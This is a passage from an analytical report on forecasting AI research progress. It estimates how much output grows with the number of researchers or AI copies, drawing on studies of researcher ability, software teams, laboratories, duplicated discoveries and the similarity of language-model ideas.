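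Even an accurate headcount can overstate the growth of research effort if later researchers are less able than earlier ones. Ekerdt and Wu (2024), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, estimated the size of this effect in the United States, where the share of the workforce in research has tripled since the 1960s. Researchers did not take the same ability test in every decade, so Ekerdt and Wu inferred ability from pay.

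Ekerdt and Wu used two patterns in pay. Since 1960, pay has become more spread out among researchers and among graduates generally, as one would expect if universities had expanded by admitting less able people. Researchers who left for other work had also been earning less than those who stayed. If the people who leave are the ones who only just chose research, this suggests that the marginal researcher is less able than the average one. Ekerdt and Wu built a model in which people decide whether to go to college and whether to do research, and chose its parameters to match these patterns. In the model, the average ability of researchers fell by 49 per cent between 1960 and 2017. In a later version, Ekerdt and Wu (2026), the fall is 52.6 per cent by 2021. Nearly all of the fall comes from the expansion of college education, and very little from graduates' choices between research and other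 jobs.

Other evidence supports this. In the 2026 version, inventors who received their first patent in the 2010s had about 43 per cent fewer citations than those who started in the 1980s, after adjusting for the year of the patent. Ekerdt and Wu caution that this could partly reflect experience, since newer inventors may need longer to master what is already known. Denmark's expansion of its doctoral programmes after 2002 provides a more direct test. Akcigit, Pearce and Prato, as cited by Ekerdt and Wu, found that the average IQ of new doctoral students dropped substantially when the programmes expanded.

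The size of the fall is less certain than its direction. The estimate depends heavily on the growing spread of pay, which could have other causes, such as companies bidding more for a few stars. Allowing immigrants to differ from other workers in ability also reduces the estimated fall since 1970 from 37.6 to 31.7 per cent.

According to the latest abstract of *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, adjusting for ability halves the measured fall in research productivity. This fall combines the effects of λ and β, and Ekerdt and Wu mainly use their result to revise β. MacAskill and Moorhouse make a different claim, crediting falling ability with about half of the stepping-on-toes effect, which would make it a correction to λ and could lead readers to adjust the wrong exponent. In Ekerdt and Wu's calculation, the adjustment makes predicted long-run growth 1.85 times higher.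 Since long-run growth depends on λ divided by β, the adjustment could mean a higher λ, a lower β, or some of each. Better data on ability therefore improve the estimate of this ratio but don't separate λ from β.

### What carries over to AI copies

Tom Davidson used both confounds to defend his 2023 takeoff model when a reviewer questioned its parallelization penalty. He argued that rising salaries make the penalty look larger than it is, and said he had based his figures for investment growth on how fast the number of people could grow. He also argued that the average quality of researchers falls as a field expands, while the quality of AI labour would not, so the penalty for AI should be smaller than human data suggest. He conceded that his own figure might still be too small.

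He seems right about pay, provided that λ applies to the number of copies. A company that doubles its copies may well drive up the price of chips. A forecast based on spending would then have the same problem as one based on research budgets, but a forecast that counts copies would not.

His point about ability also holds for identical copies of one model, but it would fail if a company short of chips switched to smaller, weaker models to run more of them. Even if all the researchers are equally able, the quality of the work may decline as their number grows, because a laboratory with ten thousand researchers has to go much further down its ranked list of ideas than one with ten.

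Together, the two corrections raise the pooled average λ from 0.2 to between 0.48 and 0.56, with an increase of 30 to 50 per cent for pay and then a further 85 per cent for ability. This is generous to Davidson's argument, because it assumes that every study used spending and assigns the whole ability adjustment to λ. The corrections also overlap. Less able researchers usually earn less, so spending figures already reflect some of the decline in ability.

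The penalty that remains after the corrections includes most of what "parallelization" suggests, namely duplicated work, coordination and waiting for steps that must be done in order. National data are not enough to separate these causes. Some of the penalty comes from rival companies working in secret, which a single company could avoid. But identical copies may duplicate more work than human researchers do, and national data include no workforce of near-identical researchers.

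Davidson's argument also leaves out a bias that favours human researchers. When a country hires more scientists, it usually buys them more equipment, and a study that counts only people attributes the equipment's contribution to them. Erdil and colleagues mention computing power for experiments as an input that such a study could miss. If λ is 0.5, labour has a weight of 0.7 and equipment a weight of 0.3, doubling both raises the pace of progress by a factor of 2^(0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3), or 1.57. A study that counted only people would estimate λ at 0.65. An AI company that doubled its copies without adding experiment compute would get a factor of only 1.27.

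This example also conflicts with the pooled average of 0.2. With these weights, the measured exponent would be at least 0.3 even if the extra scientists contributed nothing, because the equipment alone would contribute that much. Either the published estimates are much too low, or research groups duplicate one another's use of equipment as well as labour. Both explanations are plausible, and the second would be a reason to apply λ to experiment compute too, at least when a forecast covers several competing companies.

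For a forecast about AI, a λ of about 0.5 is a reasonable starting value. It is near the top of what the pooled average supports after generous corrections, and well below the 0.75 that Bloom and his co-authors assumed. The range has to be wide, perhaps 0.2 to 0.8, and is mostly a matter of judgement because no national study has measured λ well enough to narrow it. Across that range, a thousandfold increase in the number of copies would multiply effective labour by between 4 and 250.

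## Estimating coordination costs from teams, laboratories and software projects

National data combine the effect of coordination with every other cause of the parallelization penalty. Studies of teams come closer to isolating it, and the best one, on open-source software, implies a λ of roughly 0.65 to 0.8. That study misses most duplicated work, so it doesn't justify raising the starting value of 0.5. But it suggests that coordination alone would not push λ far below 0.5, except while people still have to direct the AI researchers.

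### Brooks's law

In 1975 Frederick Brooks, who had managed the development of an IBM operating system, published *The Mythical Man-Month*, a book about why large software projects run late. It is best known for Brooks's law, the claim that adding people to a late software project makes it later. Brooks argued that new people take time to train, some tasks can't be divided, and larger teams have to spend more time communicating.

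New people need training, which takes time from the people already doing the work. Suppose ten programmers have one month of work left and their manager adds ten more. In the first month the newcomers produce nothing and take up half of the original team's time, so the team does only half of the remaining work. Twenty people then need another quarter of a month for the rest, and the project finishes a week late. If the project had had two months left, adding the same newcomers would have finished it a week early. Because training slows work only temporarily, it matters a great deal for an overnight expansion but very little for a long-run λ.

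The point about indivisible tasks is the familiar problem of serial depth. Communication is the part of the argument with a formula. If everyone in a team of n people has to coordinate with everyone else, the number of links is

n(n − 1) / 2

which is 45 for 10 people and 4,950 for 100. Ten times as many people have 110 times as many links. To turn this into a value of λ, suppose each link takes 15 minutes a week from both people, out of a 40-hour week. In the team of 10, each person has nine links and 37.75 hours left for work. In the team of 100, each has 99 links and 15.25 hours left. Total working time rises from 377.5 to 1,525 hours, a factor of four, so the average λ is 0.61.

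With these numbers, total working time peaks at about 80 people, and in a team of 161 everyone spends the whole week coordinating. A power law has no such peak, so a λ fitted to small teams of this kind would be much too high for large ones.

### Hierarchy and modular design

Real organisations of 161 people get work done because most of their members never need to talk to one another. Suppose the 100 people form ten groups of ten, and only the group leaders coordinate across groups. There are 450 links within groups and 45 between leaders, and the total of 495 is a tenth of the original number. An ordinary member has nine links and a leader has 18. Total working time is about 3,750 hours, 9.9 times that of a single group of ten, and λ is almost exactly 1. Repeating the pattern for a million AI copies gives about five million links (five per copy) instead of 500 billion.

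This works only if the work can be divided the same way as the people. Software engineers try to ensure this through modular design, which splits a program into parts that interact only in a few agreed ways. A group can then rewrite the inside of its own part without consulting anyone. AI research probably divides less neatly, since one group's change to the training data can affect every other group's experiments.

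Layers also lengthen the path that information takes between people. With a million copies in groups of ten, a finding may pass through 11 handovers before it reaches a copy in a distant branch, and each handover may delay it or omit part of it.

Brooks preferred "surgical teams", in which a few specialists make most of the changes and everyone else supports them. *Revisiting Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (Gut and Goldman, 2024) summarises a study of open-source projects by Murić and colleagues that provides some evidence for this approach. Among projects with fewer than 20 contributors, productivity was higher when a few developers did most of the work and took in occasional contributions from the rest. This may be a good way to run a small team, but it offers little help to a company trying to make use of a million extra copies of an AI researcher.

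### The dispute over open-source projects

Open-source projects keep a public record of commits, which are batches of code changes, showing who changed what and when. Researchers can use these records to compare a team's output with its size week by week, but two groups that did so reached opposite conclusions.

*How Much is the Whole Really More than the Sum of its Parts?* (Sornette, Maillart and Ghezzi, 2014) covers 164 projects with between 5 and 1,678 contributors. It compares the number of commits to each project in five-day windows with the number of people who made them. On average, commits grew as the number of active people to the power 4/3, so doubling the people multiplied commits by about 2.5. Taken at face value, this is a λ above 1, a bonus for working in parallel.

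They offer two explanations. The first is that one commit can trigger another, for instance when a developer fixes a bug in somebody else's new code. The second is that contributions are so unequal that a larger group is more likely to include one of the rare people who do most of the work. In their main example, the Apache web server, this inequality alone would produce an exponent of about 1.1, but they measured 1.5. Neither explanation gives an AI company much reason to expect the same benefit from running more copies of a model. Fixing a colleague's bug counts as extra output in this measure, although it is really extra work that collaboration creates, and a thousand copies of one model do not include a few that are far more productive than the rest.

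In 2016 Ingo Scholtes, Pavlin Mavrodiev and Frank Schweitzer published a study of 58 software projects with more than 50 contributors each. They measured output as the number of characters developers changed per week. They counted everyone who had made a commit in the past 295 days as a team member, because a developer who has been inactive for longer has less than a 10 per cent chance of returning. Output per team member scaled as team size to the power −0.86. Total output therefore grew only as team size to the power 0.14, so doubling the team raised it by about 10 per cent.

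The choice of output measure explains little of this difference. Counting commits somewhat overstates the output of large teams, because their members tend to submit smaller batches to avoid conflicting changes. But when Scholtes and his colleagues counted commits instead of characters, the exponent for output per team member changed only from −0.86 to −0.75.

How each group measured team size probably matters much more. Suppose 40 people have contributed to a project in the past 295 days. In a quiet week, ten of them make three commits each, and in the week before a release, 20 of them make five each. By Sornette's method, the team has doubled and its output has risen from 30 commits to 100, an exponent of 1.7. By Scholtes's method, the team has not grown. The approaching release caused the increase in both active contributors and commits, and nobody became more productive because others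 had joined.

The 295-day window has the opposite fault, because it counts someone who corrected one typo nine months ago as a full member. In Scholtes's data, commits per listed member fell as team size to the power −0.75, but commits per person active in a given week fell only as team size to the power −0.24. About two-thirds of the measured decline therefore came from members who were inactive that week. Idle volunteers are a poor model for AI copies, because a company can switch off a copy that has nothing to do.

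In *Aristotle vs. Ringelmann*, Maillart and Sornette (2016) replied that averages are misleading when a few people do most of the work. They also argued that the results conflict less than they seem to, because their own exponent falls to around 1 or less in projects with more than 30 to 50 contributors. On this view, the two groups had mostly studied projects of different sizes.

To test whether project size explains the disagreement, Gut and Goldman applied each group's method to the other group's projects. Scholtes's method showed output growing more slowly than the team in 130 of 159 projects from Sornette's study, while Sornette's method showed it growing faster than the team in 55 of Scholtes's 58 projects. Project size evidently explains only part of the disagreement.

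Gut and Goldman also found a distortion in each method. Sornette's group had averaged only the statistically significant slopes, which discards slopes close to zero. Without this filter, the average exponent was about 15 per cent lower. Scholtes's group had included the first months of each project, when one or two people may upload code they wrote earlier, which makes tiny teams look very productive. After both corrections, with all the projects pooled, Sornette's method still shows output growing faster than the team in 85 per cent of projects, and Scholtes's method shows this in 37 per cent. Gut and Goldman did not vary the time windows for counting team members, and differences in these windows could well account for much of the remaining gap.

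### What the project data imply for λ

Gote, Mavrodiev, Scholtes et al. (2022) provide the most useful figures in *Big Data = Big Insights?*. They sampled 201 projects across the whole range of team sizes, from 2 to 1,711 people, because a random sample would consist almost entirely of tiny teams. They dropped the largest and smallest 2.5 per cent of commits, which removed many uploads of old code, and counted output and team members over the same 42 weeks.

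Output per person scaled as team size to a power between −0.20 and −0.34, depending on which of eight measures of output the study used. Adding 1 gives the exponent for total output, 0.66 to 0.80. When the study controlled for the number of colleagues whose code each developer edited and the share of edits made to other people's code, each doubling of the team reduced output per person by 22 to 30 per cent.

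| Study | Output | Who counts as the team | Exponent for total output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sornette and colleagues | commits in 5 days | people who made them | about 1.33 |
| Scholtes and colleagues | commits in 7 days | anyone active in the past 295 days | 0.25 |
| Scholtes and colleagues | characters changed in 7 days | anyone active in the past 295 days | 0.14 |
| Gote and colleagues | eight measures over 42 weeks | anyone active in the same 42 weeks | 0.66–0.80 |
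| Gote and colleagues, with controls | eight measures over 42 weeks | anyone active in the same 42 weeks | 0.48–0.64 |

The range without controls is probably better for forecasting. Someone who writes more code usually touches more colleagues' code, so the number of colleagues partly measures output, and controlling for it removes some of what large teams achieve.

Even this range is only a rough guide to λ. If two developers write the same function, both count as productive, so the exponent leaves out much of the duplication that λ should include. Other factors may make the exponent too low. Large projects tend to be older and may already have most of the features they need, in which case some of their lower output per person belongs in the difficulty exponent β. Popular projects also attract many people who make one small fix and leave. Team size alone explained at most 11 per cent of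 the variation in output per person.

Results can also depend on the software used to extract the data. In *Oops!...I did it again*, Hoess, Paradis and colleagues (2025) repeated three influential studies of software projects with four extraction tools, and the choice of tool changed the conclusion of one study. Lavazza and colleagues, cited by Gut and Goldman, analyzed data from commercial projects and in most cases could not tell with confidence whether larger projects were more or less efficient.

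Ryan Greenblatt, whose model of software progress appeared in the first section, has used a λ of 0.4 as about the harshest penalty he had heard of, and he recalled that it came from studies of software engineering. None of the studies in the table reports 0.4. The nearest figures are 0.48, at the bottom of the controlled range, and 0.25, which is low largely because of idle volunteers. The economic model GATE also uses 0.4, but Greenblatt's figure comes from memory and has not been traced to a measurement, so the two should not count as independent support for each other.

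A λ of 0.4 is more plausible as a marginal exponent for a company that is already large than as an average that starts from one person. It makes 1,000 researchers equivalent to 100 researchers working 2.5 times as fast, which is easy to believe, but also to a single researcher working 16 times as fast, which is hard to believe.

### Scientific teams and laboratories

Scientists' work resembles AI research more than volunteer programming does, but the best-known studies of scientific teams are less informative about λ. Stefan Wuchty, Benjamin Jones and Brian Uzzi (2007) examined 19.9 million papers and 2.1 million patents, and found that teams had increasingly displaced individual researchers and that their work attracted more citations. This does not show that output grows in proportion to headcount. If a paper by four people receives twice as many citations as a paper by one, their λ is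 0.5. They may still be right to collaborate if none of them could have done the project alone. That reason applies less to AI copies, because each already knows something about most fields.

Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans (2019) compared small and large teams using more than 65 million papers, patents and software products. Small teams more often produced disruptive work, meaning work that later authors cite in place of what came before it, while large teams more often developed existing ideas. The comparison can't be used to estimate λ, because it concerns the kind of work teams produce rather than the amount, and researchers may choose a team size to suit the project. The finding does give a company a reason to try many small groups of AI copies before one enormous team, though the groups might unknowingly do the same work.

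Data on laboratory size are more direct. Cook, Grange and Eyre-Walker (2015) studied 398 heads of research groups in the British life sciences. Larger groups published more papers, but a group twice the size published less than twice as many. If papers are a fair measure of progress, λ within a laboratory is below 1. The true λ could be lower than the data suggest, because able leaders attract more staff and so make large groups look productive. It could be higher for a company that adds leaders along with staff, because each of the groups studied had only one head, whose time did not grow with the group.

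### Which costs AI copies avoid

Copies of an AI system need no onboarding, so they largely avoid the training time Brooks described. They also have no careers to protect, so they lack the usual human reasons for hoarding data or defending a failing project.

Starting with shared context removes only part of the work of coordinating AI copies. A thousand copies may start the day with identical knowledge, but by evening each has read different logs. If each writes a one-page report and reads all the others, together they read about a million pages a day, and 10,000 copies would read about 100 million. AI reads quickly, but the total reading still grows with roughly the square of the number of copies, as communication channels do in Brooks's formula. The remedy is again a hierarchy in which most copies read only summaries.

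Merging has the same problem. Suppose each copy submits one change a day and any two changes have a 1 per cent chance of conflicting. With 100 copies there are about 50 conflicts a day, or one for every two changes. With 1,000 copies there are about 5,000, or five for every change. Splitting the code into ten parts, with 100 copies working on each, would bring this back to one conflict for every two changes, provided changes to different parts never conflict.

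Checking, by contrast, need not lower λ. If every ten copies need two more to review their work, the company gets 17 per cent less research from a given number of copies, but this proportion is the same at every scale, so doubling the copies still doubles the output. Overhead lowers λ only if it grows faster than the number of copies, as checking does when a reviewer has to test each change against all the others.

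The overhead of allocating work may be the hardest to avoid. The best next experiment depends on what every other copy has already found, so whoever assigns tasks has to keep up with all the results. Better ways of allocating work would be part of Trammell's parallelization technology. The experiments on AI agents discussed later address how large the overheads are today.

### When people direct the agents

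For now, a person usually assigns the tasks, and human attention does not grow with the number of AI copies. *AI and the Research Team* (Fourie, 2026) models a laboratory whose leader divides a fixed amount of attention among its projects. Output then grows as the amount of execution, such as running experiments and writing code, raised to a power below 1, which plays the same role as λ. At the paper's benchmark value of 0.6, ten times as much execution under the same leader gives about four times the output, and over the range it considers, 0.4 to 0.8, the increase is between 2.5 and 6.3 times. These values are assumptions, so they are not further evidence for a λ near 0.5.

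Fourie uses the model to predict how many people laboratories will employ. Cheaper execution leads a laboratory to take on more work, which at first increases its human staff even as AI takes over a growing share of the tasks. If AI does a task for a tenth of the human cost, staff numbers peak when AI can do about 93 per cent of the tasks. In a field where AI can eventually do all of them, staff numbers then fall until only the leader remains. Records of 2,279 research leaders showed no detectable effect of AI on the number of authors per paper through 2025, but few researchers were using AI agents regularly by then.

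The penalty in this model comes entirely from having one leader. If AI could also do the leader's job, a company could copy the leader along with the staff, and doubling the whole laboratory would double output. The only remaining losses would be those the model leaves out, such as two laboratories making the same discovery.

*The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) describes a stricter limit. Liang treats a task as a series of small decisions, some of which are novel, meaning that the agent cannot infer what the person wants. The person has to specify these decisions, check the output and correct mistakes, so human effort grows in proportion to task size. In simulations where 30 per cent of decisions were novel, a more capable agent reduced human effort per decision from 0.84 to 0.36 units, but doubling the task still doubled the effort.

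For example, suppose a researcher needs half an hour to specify and check each day-long task. In a 40-hour week the researcher can handle 80 tasks, enough for 16 agents working five days a week. Up to that point each agent adds its full output and λ is 1, but a seventeenth agent adds nothing. If better agents halve the researcher's time per task, the limit rises to 32 agents.

Liang also considers several people who each direct agents and must combine the results. The time to finish a project is

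T = W/n + q × n

where W is the human work required, n is the number of people, and q is the cost of coordinating each additional person. The best team size is the square root of W/q. Without AI, Liang sets W at 5,000 and q at 0.5, so the best team has 100 people and takes 100 units of time. Agents that multiply each person's output by ten reduce W to 500, but they raise q to 1.5 because people have more output to integrate. The best team then has 18 people and takes 55 units. If the company kept all 100 people, the project would take 155 units, longer than with no AI at all.

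These numbers are illustrative, and the result depends on people having to integrate what the agents produce. If the agents merged their own work and q stayed at 0.5, the best team would have 32 people and finish in 32 units of time. Liang acknowledges that the broader conclusion could also fail if agents learned during a task or if machines could check the results. Machines can already check some results in AI research, such as whether a new training method reduces a model's errors.

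Liang also argues that adding agents would not speed up new insights even in self-improving AI, because each insight builds on the last. The model does not establish this, because it assumes that novel decisions need a human and does not account for how many promising ideas a laboratory could pursue at once.

A forecast that starts from today's laboratories should include human attention as a separate limit, such as a maximum number of agents per person, and relax that limit as AI takes over assigning and checking work. If λ included this limit instead, the forecast would still apply a human bottleneck after people had stopped directing the work.

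## Estimating how much work is duplicated

Measures of team output miss most duplicated work. Studies that look for duplication directly find too little among human scientists to explain a λ of 0.5. Copies of one AI model repeat each other's work much more, although giving them different directions removes a lot of the repetition. The loss from duplication depends mainly on how many copies there are for each promising approach, so a λ measured on a small group may be far too high for a large one.

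### What happens when researchers choose independently

Suppose N researchers each pick one of M equally good approaches to a problem, at random and without consulting one another. The chance that one researcher passes over a particular approach is 1 − 1/M, so the chance that all N pass over it is (1 − 1/M)^N. The expected number of different approaches that somebody tries is therefore

M × (1 − (1 − 1/M)^N)

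The table gives results for 1,000 approaches. The exponent in each row is the average over the tenfold increase that ends at that row. The last column shows what a manager could achieve by giving each researcher a different approach until none are left.

| Researchers | Approaches tried, independent choice | Exponent over the last tenfold increase | Approaches tried, central allocation |
|---|---|---|---|
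| 10 | 10 | – | 10 |
| 100 | 95 | 0.98 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 632 | 0.82 | 1,000 |
| 10,000 | almost 1,000 | 0.20 | 1,000 |

The exponent measured between 100 and 1,000 researchers would be 0.82. Extrapolating to 10,000 researchers would give about 4,200 approaches, four times as many as exist.

What matters is the ratio of researchers to approaches. If x is N/M and M is large, the marginal exponent is

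x / (e^x − 1)

which is 0.95 with one researcher for every ten approaches, 0.58 with one for each, and 0.16 with three for each. If new discoveries open up approaches as fast as researchers arrive, x stays constant and duplication causes no parallelization penalty at all, because the wasted share of effort is the same at every scale.

### How often scientists make the same discovery

The sociologist Robert Merton thought that simultaneous discovery was the normal case in science. According to Brooke in the *London Review of Books*, Merton regarded a discovery with a single discoverer as a "forestalled" multiple discovery, meaning that if Darwin had not got there first, someone else would have. Ogburn and Thomas had already listed 148 cases of simultaneous discovery in 1922, though critics attacked the list as vague about what counts as the same idea, according to INSEAD Knowledge. Such a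 list can't give a rate of duplication because it leaves out discoveries made by only one person.

In *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, Hill and Stein (2025) estimated how often teams duplicate each other's work in structural biology, where researchers work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and similar molecules. Journals require them to deposit each structure in a public database, which usually keeps it hidden for two to six months until publication. If two teams deposit the same structure before either deposit becomes public, they must have been working on it independently. Hill and Stein found 1,611 such races between 1999 and 2017, involving 3,279 of 67,297 projects, or 5 per cent.

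Other fields give similar or lower figures. The table combines Hill and Stein's rate with three that come from Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*

| Evidence | What counts as duplication | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Structural biology, 1999–2017 | two teams deposit the same structure before either is public | 5% of projects |
| Survey of 1,947 scientists and mathematicians, 1966 | someone else publishes the result first | about 2.5% of projects |
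| Evolutionary medicine, 2007–2011 | two papers introduce the same lasting new term in one year | 5.6% of terms |
| US patent disputes, 1998–2014 | two applicants claim the same invention | 0.02% of applications |

The evolutionary medicine figure is probably too high, since one author may use a new term in two papers. Michaël Bikard found 10,927 pairs of medical papers that later authors regularly cite together, a sign of simultaneous discovery. But his method can only detect pairs with enough citations, so Clancy doesn't treat the count as a rate of simultaneous discovery.

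In the random-choice model, the marginal exponent is 0.97 if 5 per cent of researchers share their approach with someone else. About 72 per cent would have to share an approach for the exponent to fall to 0.5. Duplication as these studies measure it therefore explains very little of the penalty in the national data.

The true amount of duplication is surely higher. Hill and Stein's main count covers only races that both teams nearly finished, so it misses teams that gave up early. Clancy concludes that duplication is relatively common for ideas that people know will be big and uncommon for the rest, so it seems to be more common where it matters most. Scientists also try to avoid crowded topics, and if that means working on something less promising, it lowers λ without creating any duplicates.

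Researchers' impressions are a poor guide, however. The structural biologists whom Hill and Stein surveyed estimated a 27 per cent chance that a rival would beat them between submission and publication, whereas the rate in the records was 3 per cent.

Human scientists' work also diverges when they can't communicate. The First World War delayed the exchange of journals between the two sides by more than a year. In a study that Clancy describes, the titles of papers from opposing sides became less similar with each year of war. If any competent scientist would have come to most of the same ideas next, the two sides should have kept making the same discoveries. But these scientists had different teachers, colleagues and equipment, whereas copies of one model start out identical.

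### When a second attempt is useful

Some duplication is worthwhile. A second team can confirm a result and may learn something extra. In Hill and Stein's data, teams that had not finished when a rival published tended to add further structures and more analysis of what the protein does. This took time, but it turned some of the duplicated work into new work.

A second attempt at an idea is also useful because the first may fail. If one researcher botches a good idea, it may be decades before another picks it up. Clancy calculates that if the chance of someone else publishing the idea is 2 to 3 per cent a year, the chance that nobody has done so after 20 years is between 54 and 67 per cent. A laboratory that tries each idea once and discards whatever fails could therefore lose good ideas for a long time.

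λ can be higher when attempts often fail, because a repeated attempt may succeed where an earlier one didn't. Suppose there are still 1,000 approaches, but only one attempt in ten works, because most contain a bug or a bad choice of settings. Then 1,000 independent researchers get about 95 approaches to work, and 10,000 get about 632. Over that increase, λ is 0.82, compared with 0.20 when every attempt works. Unreliable researchers achieve less at every scale, but the returns from adding more of them diminish more slowly. λ could therefore fall as AI researchers become more reliable.

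AI agents have been unreliable enough to make repeated attempts worthwhile. *ResearchGym* (2026) describes tests in which an agent built on GPT-5 tried to improve on published AI research. It beat the best method it had been given in only one of 15 runs. Its average score was 39 per cent of the best published result, but the best of three runs on each task averaged 76 per cent. GPT-5 is now an old model, but results also varied with a newer one. In *Fork-and-Flush*, Cai, Ziakas and colleagues (2026) used the newer model to run eight copies of an agent on the same programming problem, and their final scores ranged from 68 to 100. The weaker runs did not catch up even with considerably more computing power.

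Repeating work only protects against failures that differ from copy to copy. If all the copies share a mistaken belief about why a training method fails, the tenth attempt will go wrong in the same way as the first.

### How similar the copies are

Similarity could mean that copies favour certain approaches, or that they never think of the others. The next table compares these cases with the original model, again with 1,000 approaches and each copy choosing independently.

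| Researchers | All approaches equally popular | Half of all choices go to ten favourites | Only 100 approaches ever considered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95 | 59 | 63 |
| 1,000 | 632 | 403 | 100 |
| 10,000 | almost 1,000 | 994 | 100 |

With 100 researchers, the two kinds of similarity look almost the same, so a small test could easily miss the difference. With 1,000, the group with favourites has tried four times as many approaches as the group with blind spots.

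The best-known evidence that language models are alike is *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), which compares the answers of more than 70 models to open-ended requests. It converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then scores how similar two lists are, with 1 for identical lists. Two answers from one model to the same request typically scored above 0.8, and different models also gave very similar answers.

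Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, reproduced the score of about 0.8 but disputed what it means. Answers to the same request that express different ideas already score about 0.7 because they share a topic and a style. Some real similarity remained after they allowed for this. When they asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, 80 per cent of the 750 answers included a river. The answers also contained a wide range of less common comparisons, though many of these came from answers that listed several metaphors. This looks more like a preference for certain ideas than an inability to produce others.

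Schaeffer and colleagues also pointed out that people have compared time to a river since antiquity, so the original study needed human answers for comparison. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) compared answers from 23 models with human answers in 13 languages and found that the models' answers were more alike than people's in every language.

Research ideas show a smaller gap on this kind of measure. Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, generated 219,655 ideas in 155 research areas, using five models and five ways of organising the agents. The average distance between two AI ideas in the same area was 0.554, compared with 0.599 for human papers, a difference of 7.5 per cent. The strongest model they tested, GPT-5.4, produced one of the narrowest ranges of ideas. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) reports that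 models lean heavily towards combining existing work, while people propose a broader range of projects.

An average distance of this kind can't be converted into a λ, because it doesn't show how many ideas are the same. Counts of distinct ideas are more useful. In a pilot study for *Diversifying Personalized Research Ideation against AI-Induced Homogenization* (2026), Claude Haiku suggested one research direction for each of 24 researchers and produced 22 distinct ideas. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) describes an earlier experiment by Si and colleagues with much more duplication, in which an AI system generated 4,000 ideas on each topic and only about 200 were unique.

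The two results may not conflict. If a model had a stock of 200 equally likely ideas, 24 requests would produce about 23 distinct ones and 4,000 requests would produce all 200. (The experiments used different systems and tasks, so the number 200 shouldn't be taken literally.) The average exponent from one request to 4,000 is 0.64, but the marginal exponent at 4,000 is practically zero.

Agents that carry out whole projects can also converge on similar methods. In one ResearchGym task, agents had to find a way to train a network on new tasks without making it forget old ones. In more than 20 runs, every agent combined a small trainable add-on with a penalty for changing whatever had mattered on earlier tasks, though they gave their methods different names. The example code they received probably explains part of this similarity. In Cai's experiment, where the agents began with empty workspaces,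 the eight runs settled into five families of solution and mostly stayed there.

### Restoring variety

Rewording a request reduces duplication a little. In Schaeffer's experiment, the best rewordings, such as telling the model to avoid the obvious metaphor, lowered the most common idea's share of classifiable answers from 48 per cent to about 35 per cent. The number of distinct ideas did not clearly rise.

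Using several models helps somewhat more. In Tang and Yang's data, the average distance between ideas from different models was 0.570, which closes about a third of the gap between AI and human ideas. The benefit may be greater in mathematics. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports that four models found 50 valid strategies missing from a reference collection for 80 problems, and most of these were each found by only one model.

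Assigning directions in advance works even better. In *Anchorless Diversification for Parallel LLM Ideation*, Ibrahim, Azad and Baten (2026) had a model divide a creative task into five broad directions, then generate 30 ideas in each and try to make every idea stand out. On a measure of how widely and evenly the ideas were spread, seven or eight of them scored as high as 150 ideas the model had generated independently. For GPT-5.4, this used only 1.6 times as much text as independent generation. The tasks were slogans, short stories and unusual uses for everyday objects, which are very different from AI research.

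The same method seems to work for research proposals. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) had six models write groups of 300 proposals and measured the share of each proposal that wasn't repeated in any similar one, giving more weight to rarer kinds of agreement. K2 Horizon scored 49 per cent for proposals on machine learning systems when each agent chose its own topic. Assigning topics raised this to 83 per cent, and letting agents read earlier proposals as well raised it to 85 per cent, about the same as for human papers. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite improved from 17 to 53 per cent with both changes, so they don't bring every model up to the level of human papers.

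However, a varied set of proposals can still be poor. Zhong and colleagues also checked whether the proposals, based on papers up to 2025, anticipated what human researchers published in 2026. The AI groups reached only 18 per cent of the human level. Making two of the groups up to 17 times larger helped little, and the gains levelled off. The models often identified the same problems as people but rarely the same solutions. Reviewers who didn't know which documents came from AI rated the expected success of AI proposals with no human counterpart at 47 out of 100, against 72 for human papers with no AI counterpart. So the human solutions that the AI groups missed were probably better than the AI ones, not just different. However, none of the six models was among the strongest available.

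Results for product ideas are more hopeful. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues, 2026) found that the coverage of AI ideas kept widening as their number rose from 100 to 1,000, until it was close to the human level. Combining models from different companies, or giving a model varied personas and constraints, also restored most of the missing variety. But the result for research ideas is the better guide for AI software, because a research idea has to work, while a new gadget for students only has to be different and appealing.

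Developers can also change the model itself. *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science* (2026) describes training a small model for originality, which raised its coverage of seven types of research from 0.74 to 0.94, out of a maximum of 1. This somewhat supports Trammell's expectation that AI teams will eventually be more varied than human ones. He argues that neural networks are much easier to reshape than brains, so developers could make copies think differently through extra training and learning on the job.

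### Cloning one researcher

*Rebooting the Singularity*, a paper that Tom Davidson co-wrote, assumes by default that the AI research workforce grows in proportion to effective computing power. In an online discussion of the paper, a critic objected that running two copies of an AI system is not like hiring two people, because each person brings different ideas, training and experience.

Davidson's co-author replied with a thought experiment about Ava, a talented researcher at a leading laboratory. Suppose the laboratory could either copy Ava many times or hire the same number of extra engineers. The copies would not bring new backgrounds, but they could retrain and develop new ideas, as engineers often do. The average quality of the hires would fall as the laboratory used up the available talent. The co-author conceded that proportional growth was not true by definition but thought it was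 approximately right.

The critic accepted that the first few copies of Ava would add nearly their full output. But in a large company made up entirely of Avas, every worker would have the same blind spots, and each additional copy would add less.

They are both right, but for groups of different sizes. Suppose Ava would only consider 100 of the 1,000 approaches. Ten Avas choosing independently would try 9.6 different approaches on average, and ten people with varied backgrounds would try almost exactly ten. Ava's greater ability would easily make up for this difference. But 1,000 Avas would try 100 approaches and 1,000 varied people would try 632, so the varied group would do better even if its members were only a fifth as productive. Trammell's comparison of a hundred Einsteins with one Einstein and one Bohr illustrates the same point, though in his comparison variety outweighs ability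 at a much smaller group size than in this example.

The co-author's point about talent removes one cause of the human penalty, but it does not show that λ is close to 1, because equally able researchers can still duplicate each other's work.

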